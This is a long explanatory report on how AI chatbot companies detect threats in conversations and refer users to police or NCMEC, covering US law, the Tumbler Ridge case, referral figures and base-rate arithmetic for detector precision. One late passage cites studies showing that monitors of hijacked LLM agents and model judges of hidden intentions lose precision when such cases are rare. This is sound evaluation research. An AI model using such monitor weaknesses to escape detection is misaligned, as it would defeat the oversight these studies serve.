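# Alert Volume and Triage Capacity When AI Companies Report Users to the Authorities

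## How a flagged conversation reaches the authorities

AI companies scan the conversations that people hold with chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude for signs of misuse. They pass some of what they find to the police, or to a clearinghouse, a body that collects reports from many companies and sends each one to the right agency. Such a report costs the company little to send and costs the agency a great deal to assess. Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024), in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, interviewed 66 people who work in or around the American system for reporting child sexual abuse online. One of them, an employee of a non-governmental organisation, put the gap in units of time: a platform can detect, report and suspend in milliseconds, whereas an investigation takes months. A company can multiply its reports by changing a setting. Police forces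 cannot multiply detectives that way, so every agency has a triage capacity, the number of reports that it can properly assess in a given time. (Triage means sorting incoming reports by urgency and promise before investigating them.)

### Five stages

A company referral is a report about a user that a company makes to the authorities on its own initiative. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo et al., 2026) divides the process into five stages: conversation, detection, review, referral and subsequent use. In one of its examples, from September 2026, a woman in Florida wrote to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic's monitoring software flagged the messages, staff reviewed them, the company contacted the authorities, and officers arrested the woman on a charge of making written threats.

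In the first stage, the user writes to the model and the model replies. No third party takes part, but the company keeps the exchange on its servers, including anything the user has written about other people.

Software scans conversations and files for the kinds of misuse the company has chosen to detect, and automatically marks, or flags, possible cases before any employee reads them. To detect images of child abuse, the software often computes a hash, a code derived from the file, and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. There is no such list for threats typed in ordinary words, so the software must estimate from context whether the writer is planning an attack, joking or drafting a novel.

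A person may then review the flagged conversation. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published the fullest account of this stage. Its trained staff examine the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time. They send cases with signs of serious real-world harm to a deeper investigation under "structured criteria", which the company has not published. Meta, Google and xAI state only that staff may read conversations, and do not link this to decisions about contacting the police. Reviewers at any of these companies know little about a user beyond the user's words, and cannot look up a criminal record or find out whether there is a gun in the house.

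Review is also the first stage that a high volume of alerts can overwhelm. One company in the study by Grossman and colleagues turned on PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hash-matching service, and within 90 minutes had enough matches, many of them false, to occupy its small team of moderators for eight months. Such a company can hire more moderators, narrow its search, or send reports that nobody on its staff has read.

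The company decides whether to refer a flagged case. The standard a case must meet before referral is the escalation threshold, and most disputes about reporting are about where to set it. The company also chooses how much to hand over, which can include all or part of the conversation and the account details that identify the user. In its terms, Anthropic reserves the right to report information "including but not limited to Inputs, Outputs ...". The police need legal process to compel the company to hand over anything it has not sent.

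In the last stage, investigators, prosecutors and courts make the decisions, and the company loses control of the material. A company may refer a conversation to prevent an attack, and a prosecutor may then use the same conversation to punish its author. Cheon and colleagues argue that the second use needs its own justification, partly because some laws against threats assume that a threat reached another person, or could have. It is an open legal question whether text typed only to a machine meets that condition. Cheon and colleagues propose that a judge should review the matter separately before the state punishes someone for the conversation itself.

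### Two legal routes

The Stored Communications Act of 1986, a US federal law, generally forbids online providers from voluntarily disclosing the contents of users' communications to the government or anyone else. Companies report users mainly through two exceptions to that rule, which differ in who sets the threshold for reporting.

The first route is compulsory. Under section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code, a provider that gains "actual knowledge" of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). The duty applies whether or not a child is in immediate danger, so it covers a decades-old image that has circulated as a joke as well as a new one. The statute largely leaves the contents of the report to the company's discretion. It also does not require companies to scan for such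 material, and a company that never does so will seldom acquire the knowledge that triggers the duty. The absence of a scanning requirement helps keep courts from treating companies as agents of the state.

In May 2024, U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures on Reporting via Technology Act*, known as the REPORT Act, added two offences to those that providers must report: sex trafficking of minors and the enticement of minors into sexual activity. Software can match a known image against a list, but enticement and trafficking mostly take the form of conversation, which a person or a system has to interpret. The Act allowed NCMEC to issue guidelines on the signs of both offences, and NCMEC did so that year.

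The Act also raised the maximum fines for companies that knowingly fail to report. For a first failure, the maximum rose from $150,000 to $850,000 for companies with at least 100 million monthly users and to $600,000 for smaller ones. For later failures, it rose from $300,000 to $1 million and $850,000 respectively. The Act does not penalise companies for reports that turn out to be useless. It also helps investigators with long queues by requiring companies to preserve the reported contents for a year, up from a minimum of 90 days. A former police officer told Grossman and colleagues that under the old rule, the platform had often discarded crucial account information by the time a detective reached a report.

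The second route, under Section 2702(b)(8), allows but does not oblige a provider to disclose the contents of communications to a government body. The provider must believe in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. A parallel clause covers account records. OpenAI faced this choice in June 2025, when it suspended a user's account but did not notify the police. The user went on to kill eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

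A company might also invoke other exceptions in the Act. One covers the protection of the provider's own rights or property. Another covers contents that the provider came upon inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime, though "inadvertently" fits poorly when the provider used a system built to find such contents.

It is unsettled whether these rules bind chatbot companies. The Act regulates two kinds of provider: electronic communication services, which let people send and receive messages, and remote computing services, which store or process data for the public. Its drafters had messages between people in mind, whereas a chatbot user writes to a machine. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) argues that this difference doesn't matter. For more than twenty years, courts have treated traffic between a browser and a website as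 electronic communication, even though one end is a computer, and they have counted the words typed into a search engine as contents of a communication. By that reasoning, a user's prompts and the model's replies are contents too.

The federal government appears to agree, but the evidence for this is weak. A federal agent from Homeland Security Investigations cited the Stored Communications Act in an affidavit for a warrant to search OpenAI's records. Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may simply have copied the wording from a template for email cases. A legal panel whose discussion the law firm Perkins Coie published also thought that many chatbots are likely to fall under both definitions, though its opinion, while respectable, is not a ruling.

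Whether the Act covers chatbots affects how low a company may set its escalation threshold. If it does, the company may report a threat of violence only under one of the Act's exceptions, which for most threats requires a good-faith belief that there is an emergency. The company may not set its threshold lower than that. If the Act does not cover chatbots, the limits come instead from the company's own promises to its users and any other privacy law that applies. In either case, the Act does not require a company to report a planned shooting.

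### Who receives the reports

NCMEC is a private non-profit organisation that Congress authorised in 1984 as a national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children. In 2022 it drew roughly 68% of its revenue from government contracts and grants. It opened the CyberTipline in 1998 and received 21.3 million reports through it in 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. The senders now include AI companies such as xAI and Character Technologies, which runs a service for chatting with invented characters.

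For each report, NCMEC tries to locate the suspect or the child, checks whether the same email or internet address appeared in earlier reports, and chooses an agency to send the report to. It grades a report as a "referral" if it contains enough information for the police to act on, and as "informational" if it doesn't or if it concerns a viral image that companies have reported many times. (This use of "referral" is unrelated to the term company referral.) Reports with imagery from a known series can go out within minutes, while those that wait for an analyst typically take a few days.

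Most reports that stay in the United States go to the Internet Crimes Against Children (ICAC) task forces or to federal agencies. The 61 task forces are regional, federally funded bodies that train local police and support their investigations of these crimes. A task force can investigate a report, pass it to a local police department, or decide that nobody should investigate it. The FBI and Homeland Security Investigations also have access to the reports, and NCMEC sends federal agencies those it cannot tie to a particular state. More than three quarters of the reports in 2025 concerned uploads by users outside the United States. NCMEC has partners in the police forces of 170 countries and territories, and it forwards most foreign reports automatically, without analyzing them.

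NCMEC is the only one of these bodies that cannot drop a report. Section 2258A requires it to make every report available to law enforcement, including those it considers worthless. The statute does not require police, American or foreign, to investigate them. In practice, American officers usually take the "informational" label to mean that they can ignore a report. Reports without that label are harder to set aside, because a force's own policy may require officers to process all of them, however unpromising they look.

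NCMEC must sometimes forward a file that it is not allowed to open. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court held that NCMEC counts as part of the government, or as its agent, under the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional rule against unreasonable searches. Without a warrant, officials may repeat a private company's search but may not go beyond it. If an employee opened the image before the company reported it, NCMEC and the police may open it too. If only software examined it, they need a warrant under *Ackerman* and a 2021 ruling, *United States v. Wilson*. Two other appeals courts have been more lenient when the file's hash matches an image that company staff had viewed before, but many American police forces now seek a warrant to be safe. Skipping human review therefore saves a company minutes but adds hours of work for detectives and judges, sometimes for a file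 that turns out to be a meme.

Reports of violent threats go directly from the company to law enforcement. The emergency exception provides for no clearinghouse, so the company has to work out where the user lives and whether to contact a local force, the FBI or police abroad. No intermediary merges duplicate reports, adds a location or identifies weak cases. The exception governs only what the company may disclose and imposes no duty on the agency that receives the report.

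### What does not count as a company referral

Companies also hand over conversations when police who already suspect a crime ask for them. If the police have a warrant, a judge has reviewed their suspicion before the company discloses anything. OpenAI's policy is to release the content of conversations to American police only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. xAI's policy is looser and also mentions subpoenas and court orders. The police can ask for a conversation without knowing who the user is. The warrant to OpenAI that Pfefferkorn describes sought the account of an unidentified person who had typed a particular prompt. In a separate warrant to xAI, the FBI named its suspect.

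Emergency requests are easier to confuse with company referrals, since both can rest on section 2702(b)(8). In an emergency request, an officer who already fears for someone's life asks the company for data without a warrant, and the company may agree. The request comes from an investigation the agency chose to open, so it doesn't add to the number of unsolicited reports. A case can also change category, as when a company refers a threat and the police return with a warrant for the rest of the account. Cheon and colleagues also exclude referrals that begin with a public post or a tip from another user, because someone outside the company has seen the content and can report it.

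Some alerts go to a parent or a contact the user has chosen, rather than to the authorities. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police. Since May 2026 it has let ChatGPT users name a trusted contact, whom it may notify if the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. Trained staff review each case first, aiming to do so in under an hour, and the notice contains no chat details. Meta alerts parents when a teenager's conversation with its chatbot suggests self-harm, and it prefers to send the alert when the meaning is ambiguous. A mistaken alert to a parent or trusted contact can harm a family, but it doesn't use any of an agency's triage capacity.

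## Which conversations AI companies refer

The law lets AI companies decide whether to report violent threats, so each company sets its own threshold for escalating them. OpenAI's threshold has had the hardest public test, in the case of the Tumbler Ridge killer.

### Tumbler Ridge

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, from the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). OpenAI's software flagged the account, and about a dozen employees debated what to do. The Next Web (2026) reported that some recommended calling the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account for breaking its usage policy and told nobody outside the company.

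OpenAI later told the Associated Press that its threshold for referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that its reviewers had found no credible or imminent planning (*Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago*, 2026). The reviewers seem to have treated the absence of a plan as the absence of a sufficient risk, though a person can be dangerous without confiding a plan to a chatbot. OpenAI also told Seek Your Sounds that it tries not to over-enforce, because an unannounced police visit to a user's home can cause distress and because of the user's privacy (*Tumbler Ridge school shooter ChatGPT account banned*).

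On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, shot dead her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a teacher's aide at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) disclosed that she had a history of mental health contacts with police. A referral in June could therefore have reached officers with access to information that OpenAI's reviewers lacked, though nobody can know whether those officers would have acted on it.

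OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the killings. Once the police had released the killer's name, the company found that she had opened a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. It passed that account to the police as well. OpenAI had banned her instead of referring her to the police, and the ban had not kept her off ChatGPT. In April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the town to apologise, as Fortune reported in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026).

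One missed killer is weak evidence that the threshold was too high, because OpenAI has not published how many other users wrote similar scenes that month and harmed nobody. Staff who looked at the same flagged conversations disagreed about whether to call the police, so the threshold evidently left a good deal to the judgment of whoever applied it.

### How OpenAI's threshold changed

Sixteen days after the killings, Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. She said the company still required an imminent and credible risk but had changed what could count as evidence of one. Reviewers may now refer a case if they think there may be a risk of imminent violence, even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help them with difficult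 cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June.

OpenAI told its users about the new rule two months later, in *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026). The wording differs slightly from the letter's, saying that a user might not "explicitly" discuss the target, means and timing. This leaves it unclear whether reviewers must be able to infer a target from the context or don't need one at all. OpenAI also now writes of "harm to others" rather than serious physical harm, and says "we notify law enforcement", whereas in August 2025 it said it "may refer" such cases. These last two changes may or may not be deliberate.

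Without a target, a weapon or a date, reviewers have to rely on less definite signs, such as a user's behaviour over time. Cheon and colleagues accept that the change will catch attacks the old rule missed, but they worry that companies will report people for what they might do rather than for a plan they have revealed. They would allow an exception to the imminence requirement only where the conversation shows concrete preparations, such as buying a gun or scouting a location, and a person has confirmed that the user intends to attack and could realistically do so. The published accounts of Van Rootselaar's chats mention scenarios of gun violence but no such preparations. If those accounts are complete, OpenAI would now refer her, but the proposed exception would not cover her.

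O'Leary dated the work with outside experts to "several months ago", which would be before the killings. Her letter does not mention rechecking accounts that OpenAI had banned for violence under the old criteria. Doing so might have identified the June account in time, but it would also have given the police a batch of old cases to sort through at once.

O'Leary made three further promises that affect what reaches the police. OpenAI would set up direct points of contact with Canadian law enforcement, improve its detection of banned users who return, and periodically reassess the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence. These flagging thresholds are separate from the escalation threshold. If the software flags more conversations, reviewers see more cases, and referrals can rise even if the standard for referral doesn't change.

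### How many referrals the companies make

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or more than two a day. It disclosed the figure on 30 October, and *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) lists what was missing. OpenAI did not name the countries or agencies that received the referrals, separate threats against particular people from broader plots, or give the number of arrests and charges. It also did not give the number of users and conversations behind the cases, or a figure for any earlier quarter. The lack of an earlier figure is especially unfortunate because readers cannot tell whether the looser criteria produced ten more referrals a quarter or a hundred and fifty.

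The company claimed that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". It linked to two news reports in support, one about an arrest in Brazil and the other about a cyberstalking case in Florida. Two cases out of more than 200 show that some referrals lead to police action, but not how many do.

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports of child sexual exploitation to the CyberTipline, or about 700 a day, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. These reports outnumber its police referrals by roughly 300 to one. In the same half-year, OpenAI received 28 emergency requests from governments, or about 14 a quarter. It made about fourteen times as many police referrals in the third quarter.

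Two more reports a day, spread over an unknown number of countries, would add little to the workload of a police force that already handles CyberTipline reports. But someone has to interpret the words in each report, possibly that same night. The volume could also grow quickly, since the current figure depends on one company's criteria.

OpenAI says that most of its enforcement actions, including bans for violence, involve only the company and the user, not the police. It has not published a count of those bans, which, compared with the number of referrals, would be the best available measure of how high the threshold for referral is. The company is also adding measures short of referral. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which someone fixates on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings.

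OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. It is to include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data", but the company has not committed to any particular statistic. It has not promised to publish referrals by country or the number of bans, Rijo notes, though neither figure would identify a user.

Figures from other companies are scarcer. Anthropic's *System trust reporting* page links to half-yearly reports on government requests, and the company separately counts the content it reports to NCMEC, which came to 613 pieces in the first half of 2025. There seems to be no equivalent count of violent threats, so journalists have had to add up cases as they surface. When the Florida arrest became public in October 2026, Tom's Hardware called the conversation at least the third of its kind to reach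 the police since August, in a headline that Slashdot reposted in *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026). That count is a minimum because it includes only the cases that reporters heard about.

The RCMP confirmed that OpenAI contacted it after Tumbler Ridge, but it does not appear to have published how many referrals it receives from AI companies. Without that count, Canadians cannot check whether the promised change in criteria has had any effect in Canada.

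### What six companies publish about their criteria

If the numbers are missing, written policies are the next best evidence of what companies refer. In October 2026, Cheon and colleagues collected 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI: privacy policies, terms of use, safety notices, and policies and reports on government requests. They compared these documents with eight criteria they think a referral should meet. They excluded reports of child sexual abuse material because the law requires companies to make them.

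The criteria come mainly from three sets of American rules about breaking a confidence to prevent harm: the health privacy law HIPAA, the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act, and California's rules for psychotherapists. Each criterion is required, presumptive or recommended. A company cannot justify a referral that fails a required criterion. It can justify one that fails a presumptive criterion only under a narrow exception published beforehand. Recommended criteria add protection for the user, but a company can justify a referral that fails them.

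Four requirements are strict. The threat must involve serious harm to life or physical safety. A person must review the case before referral and judge it on facts in the conversation, and the company must already have published which kinds of facts are decisive. The company must send only the information needed to prevent the harm. It must also tell users in advance how detection, review and referral work.

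Imminence and an identifiable target are presumptive criteria. Although all three sets of rules demand imminence in some form, Cheon and colleagues deliberately made it presumptive rather than required, because a strict rule would exclude someone who describes buying a gun for an attack but has not chosen a day.

Under the recommended criteria, companies should report only risks to others to the police, direct people at risk of self-harm to crisis services, and tell the user about the referral once the danger has passed. The remaining criterion, separate control over punishment, is the state's responsibility, so the study did not grade companies on it.

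Three evaluators, all authors of the study, then made eight judgements about each company, or 48 in total, counting advance notice and later notification separately. All three agreed on 41. They split two to one on the other seven, and the study used the majority reading.

| Company | Harm that can lead to a referral | Is imminence a condition? | Who decides | What the company may send | What users learn in advance |
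|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Planned violence against others | Yes | Trained staff | Types of information named, no limit on amount | The procedure and a general standard |
| Microsoft | Emergencies, and also crimes against the company, its staff or its customers | No, emergencies are one ground among several | Unspecified | Types named, and "limited information" | The situations only |
| Meta | Risk of death or injury, listed beside property, fraud and other grounds | No, it appears only in an example | Unspecified | Unspecified | The situations, and that detection can lead to police contact |
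| Anthropic | Serious harm to any person or to property | No mention | Unspecified | Types named, list left open | The situations only |
| xAI | Harm to personal safety, rights or property | No mention | Unspecified | The user's inputs and the model's outputs | The purpose only |
| Google | Harm to safety, rights or property | No mention | Unspecified | "Personal information" | The purpose only |

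None of the six companies requires an identifiable target before it refers a conversation. None publishes the facts that decide a case, and none promises to tell users after it has referred them, though five have a policy of telling users when a government asks for their data. Only OpenAI has said that it does not refer self-harm cases to the police. xAI and Google do not name the police as a recipient and write only of disclosing information to others or outside the company.

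Much of OpenAI's lead depends on which of its two documents evaluators follow. Its safety notice limits referral to imminent violence, but its later privacy policy still permits sharing user data with governments for other purposes, such as protecting the company's property. OpenAI has not made clear which document prevails. Cheon and colleagues followed the safety notice because it is narrower and more specific. In a first round of judgements they had followed the privacy policy, and all three evaluators had found that OpenAI, like every other company, did not limit itself to imminent threats or to risks to life and safety. Under either reading, OpenAI leads on human review, on describing its procedure and on self-harm.

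Other results depend just as much on which documents count. Microsoft's better marks are based on a company-wide question-and-answer page, and its documents don't establish that the page covers conversations with its chatbot, Copilot. The evaluators did not count Anthropic's exception for imminent physical harm or death because it appears in a policy on government requests. If they had counted it, Anthropic would be classed as naming imminent danger as one ground for referral, though still not the only one.

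A more basic limit of any such study is that public documents show what a company has told its users, while its staff may work to a stricter or looser standard. Learning what companies actually refer would require examining the cases themselves. Anthropic's terms reserve "sole discretion", and they would read the same whether its team applied an exacting test or was careless. The high agreement among the three evaluators shows only that they applied the same guidelines alike. The documents can also lag behind practice. OpenAI's looser criteria became public in a letter to a foreign minister before they appeared in any notice to users.

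### Threats against a company's own staff

The San Francisco Standard obtained police records showing that Anthropic, which has its headquarters in San Francisco, reported threats against its executives and employees to the city's police at least nine times in 2026. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) summarised the Standard's findings. In five of those cases, the user had made the threat in a conversation with Claude or with the company's customer support service. Each time, Anthropic gave the police identifying details such as names, email addresses, phone numbers and billing addresses, even when its own security staff doubted the threat.

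On 29 July a user told Claude they would take plastic explosives to Anthropic's San Francisco office that afternoon. Claude replied with a suicide helpline and the emergency number. Anthropic reported the message to the police the next day, after the afternoon had passed without an attack. Its analyst told the police that the offices were closed that week and that he did not think the threat was credible. The report could hardly meet a test of imminent and credible risk by then, though it may have had other uses, such as helping the police deal with a repeat offender.

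In August another user wrote that he had bought a semi-automatic rifle and had Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "in his sights". The man later told the Standard that he had been joking and was embarrassed. The employee who spoke to the police was not worried for his own safety but wanted the incident documented.

A case from June looks stronger. A man in Oklahoma, angry about a refund and unable to reach a human agent, wrote in a support chat that he would come to the office with his pistol. A security employee ran a background check, found a history of violent crime and judged the threat credible, but noted that Anthropic has no office in Oklahoma. The man thought the company had done the right thing, and said it never closed his account. When the company is the target, its security department can investigate before calling the police, whereas reviewers of ordinary flagged conversations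 have no background check to go on.

In the July and August cases, which involved threats against Anthropic itself, the company reported users whom its own employee did not fear or did not believe. That is a lower standard than the one OpenAI publishes, but it did not breach Anthropic's own published policy, which covers serious harm to any person or to property and does not require the harm to be imminent. It is harder to establish whether Anthropic reports threats to its chief executive more readily than threats to strangers, because these records concern only threats against the company, and nobody outside it has seen the threats against other people that it decided not to report. The known case in Florida involved a threat to a sheriff's office and a later mention of acquiring a gun, which suggests a higher bar for threats against others, but one case is not enough to establish this.

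There are decent reasons for a company to treat threats against itself differently from threats against others. A company that receives a threat is a potential victim, and victims routinely report threats to the police without first proving that an attack is imminent. A threat typed into a support chat is also addressed to the company, so it is less of a private confidence than a diary entry. Microsoft's policy makes this distinction by treating a crime against the company or its employees as a separate ground for reporting. The law may support it too, because the Stored Communications Act's exception for a provider's own rights or property does not require an emergency. That exception covers a bomb threat against the company's office fairly well, but not a threat to shoot up a school.

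When the company is the possible victim, it has a strong incentive to be cautious on its own behalf, and it can see conversations that an ordinary victim could not. Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal in July that it tracks worrying behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process", and had already been tracking several of the people it reported. The journalist Daniel Boguslaw, writing in *The American Prospect*, calls this "pre-crime" policing and fears that it will extend to activists who oppose AI. His evidence that the company monitors protests is solid, since it comes from an interview with its own security managers, but he does not show that Anthropic reported anybody to the police for protesting.

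Boguslaw also notes that in the rifle case, Anthropic gave the police the user's name but refused to show them his messages, citing internal policy. But after a man in South Korea threatened its headquarters, the company shared his messages and user data with the FBI, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026). The police who visited him found no dangerous materials. Withholding messages protects the user's privacy to some degree, but it leaves the police with a named suspect and a second-hand account of his words, so they can't easily tell a joke from a threat without getting a warrant or visiting him.

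## The actionable rate, and why it is low for rare threats

Police forces often judge the reports they receive by the actionable rate, the share they can act on. When a threat is rare enough, even a company with an excellent detector and diligent reviewers will send the police mostly false reports, so a low rate does not necessarily mean that the company has been careless.

### Precision, recall and base rate

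Precision is the share of reports that concern a real threat, and recall is the share of real threats that the company reports. The base rate is the share of all users who pose a real threat. A company could reach perfect recall by reporting every user, but its precision would then equal the base rate. It can in principle learn its precision by following up on its reports. Recall is harder to measure, because a threat that the detector missed usually becomes known only if the user attacks someone.

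Precision follows from three numbers. Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the detector's recall and *f* its false-flag rate, meaning the share of harmless users whom it wrongly flags. Out of *N* users, *bN* pose a threat, and the detector flags *rbN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* users are harmless, and it flags *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags, *N* cancels out:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

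This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is easier to use in the form of odds:

correct flags / false flags = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [*r* / *f*]

Here *b* / (1 − *b*) is the odds that a randomly chosen user poses a threat. The likelihood ratio, *r* / *f*, is how many times more likely the detector is to flag a dangerous user than a harmless one. If dangerous users become ten times rarer, the likelihood ratio must be about ten times higher to keep precision the same.

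*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies this formula to the tools that American courts use to predict which defendants will commit violence if released before trial. For a "high risk" label to be right half the time, the likelihood ratio must be at least 32 if 3% of defendants commit violence, and 99 if 1% do. Existing tools seem to have ratios between 2 and 6. One of them, COMPAS, had a ratio of 4.3 in a Florida county where 17.3% of defendants met a broad definition of violent reoffending, and 47% of its "high risk" labels were right. With the same ratio and a base rate of 3%, only 12% of those labels would be right.

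A company cannot fix low precision by rescaling its detector's risk scores. Pollanen proves that rescaling leaves the likelihood ratio at each cut-off unchanged if it keeps people in the same order. Precision improves only if the company raises the cut-off, which usually lowers recall, or finds better evidence.

### A worked example

Suppose that a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom plan violence, and that the company's detector catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else. These numbers are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy. The detector would correctly flag 90 people and wrongly flag about 10,000, a precision of 0.9%. About 99 of every 100 flags would therefore be wrong, even though the detector's likelihood ratio is 9,000, more than a thousand times that of the courtroom tools.

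Staff then review the flags, keeping 80% of the true ones and 2% of the false ones. The police receive 72 true reports and 200 false ones, so precision rises to 26%. Human review does most of the work of making the reports usable, but it has a price: the reviewers dismiss 18 people who really are planning violence, and recall falls from 90% to 72%. (The total of 272 reports happens to be close to OpenAI's quarterly count of referrals, but it is no guide to OpenAI's precision.)

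The result depends heavily on the base rate, which no company knows. If 1,000 users were planning violence instead of 100, 78% of reports would be correct with the same software and staff. With only 10 such users, about 3% would be correct.

The assumed false-flag rate of 0.01% is also optimistic. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial service that screens text for harm, and the service wrongly flagged 1.3% of harmless English texts. Those texts were deliberately hard, so ordinary conversations should cause fewer mistakes, but 1.3% is 130 times the assumed rate. The service made no false flags in three of the six categories tested, but each category had fewer than 120 harmless English texts, too few to rule out a false-flag rate of 3.2%. To show with reasonable confidence that its rate was below 0.01%, a company would have to run its detector on about 30,000 harmless conversations without a single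 false flag.

A detector's precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, also depends on how closely the harmless cases resemble real threats. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined software that looks for AI agents under an attacker's control. One detector ranked hijacked agents above others 88% of the time. When it was set to catch 80% of attacks and 2% of cases were attacks, it raised 12 false alerts for every true one. If only one case in a thousand were an attack, its precision would be 0.4%. At the 2% base rate, precision was 11.7% if all the harmless cases were ordinary, but 3.9% if they all resembled attacks. Chatbot companies see many harmless conversations that resemble threats, since people use chatbots to write thrillers, plan video games and vent about their bosses.

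The ranking score in that study (AUROC, or AUC) does not change when attacks become rarer, so a company could quote an impressive score for a detector whose alerts are nearly all false. Using an AI model as the judge doesn't solve this problem. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tested how well language models spot hidden intentions in the output of other models. The judges' precision was high when hidden intentions were common in the test, but collapsed when the share fell to 5%. Most of the judges also missed many real cases when they weren't told which kind of intention to look for.

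A single figure for precision can also hide large differences between groups of users. Pollanen gives an example with two groups of defendants, in each of which 3% are dangerous. A tool that counts risk markers, such as past arrests, catches 62.4% of the dangerous people in both groups. But harmless people in the more heavily policed group have more markers on record, so the tool wrongly flags 14.8% of them, against 1.1% in the other group. Its precision is 11% in the more heavily policed group and 64% in the other. A company that counts a user's flags over time could similarly mistake a crime novelist for a threat, since the novelist may collect dozens of flags.

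### The marginal report

When a company fails to report a user who then carries out an attack, the obvious demand is that it report more users. Suppose the company in the example loosens its detector so that it catches 95% of the people planning violence and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Its reviewers work exactly as before.

| | Strict detector | Loose detector | Added by loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
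| True flags | 90 | 95 | 5 |
| False flags | about 10,000 | about 100,000 | about 90,000 |
| True reports after review | 72 | 76 | 4 |
| False reports after review | about 200 | about 2,000 | about 1,800 |
| Precision of the reports | 26% | 3.7% | 0.2% |

A marginal report is one that the company sends only because it lowered its threshold. About one in 450 marginal reports is true. The average precision of 3.7% overstates the benefit of lowering the threshold, because it includes the 72 true reports that the police would have received anyway. The two measures differ because a sensible detector flags the clearest cases first, so lowering the threshold further adds weaker ones. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), which reviews how companies scan messages for child abuse, describes the same trade-off, in which reducing one kind of error typically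 increases the other.

Four more true reports could mean four attacks prevented, and a society might accept 1,800 false reports for that. Whether it should depends on how much a false report burdens the police and harms the person reported, which Bayes' theorem can't determine. But the choice should be based on marginal precision, and outsiders can't calculate that if a company publishes only its average precision. The example also favors the looser setting, because it assumes that staff review 100,000 flags as accurately as 10,000.

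### Five meanings of "actionable"

Precision concerns whether a threat or offence was real. When an agency calls a report actionable, it may mean any of five things:

- The report has enough information to identify someone. This is close to what NCMEC means by its "referral" label.
- It describes a plausible offence.
- It led the agency to open an investigation.
- It led to an arrest.
- It prevented a harm.

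One set of reports can score very differently on each. The best published example comes from Ireland, where the national police, An Garda Síochána, received 4,192 reports from NCMEC in 2020. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked what happened to those reports and published the answers in *An Garda Síochána unlawfully retains files on innocent people* (2022).

The police called 409 of the reports "actionable" and said they had completed files on 265 of those. They classed 852 as child abuse material and 471 as not. The 471 included pictures of children playing on a beach. Another 940 had internet addresses that produced no leads. In 506, the police could not determine the age of the person shown. They classed 606 as "below the threshold", 333 as viral content, 75 as self-generated images and 51 as adult material. ICCL asked what "actionable" meant and had not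 received an answer a year later.

The categories add up to exactly 4,192 if the completed files are counted as actionable and the adult material is counted within another category, such as the 471. This suggests that the 852 reports marked as child abuse material are separate from the 409 actionable ones. If so, the police had 852 reports of real abuse imagery that they did not consider actionable, and they must have used "actionable" to mean more than that an offence was plausible.

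Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) publishes less detail about a much larger number of reports. It received 205,728 from NCMEC in 2024, of which 106,353 were criminally relevant under German law, according to the press release for the *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025), an official overview of sexual offences against children. According to heise online's *Sexual abuse*, BKA president Holger Münch said that the office forwarded cases to state authorities about 16,000 times and that 75% of leads identify a suspect.

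| Meaning of "actionable" | Ireland, 2020 | Germany, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Enough information to identify someone | At most 78% | 75% of "leads" |
| Plausible offence | 20%, or 30% if all the "actionable" reports qualify | 52% |
| Investigation opened | 10% | About 8%, counting cases forwarded to state authorities |
| Arrest | No figure | No figure |
| Harm prevented | No figure | No figure |

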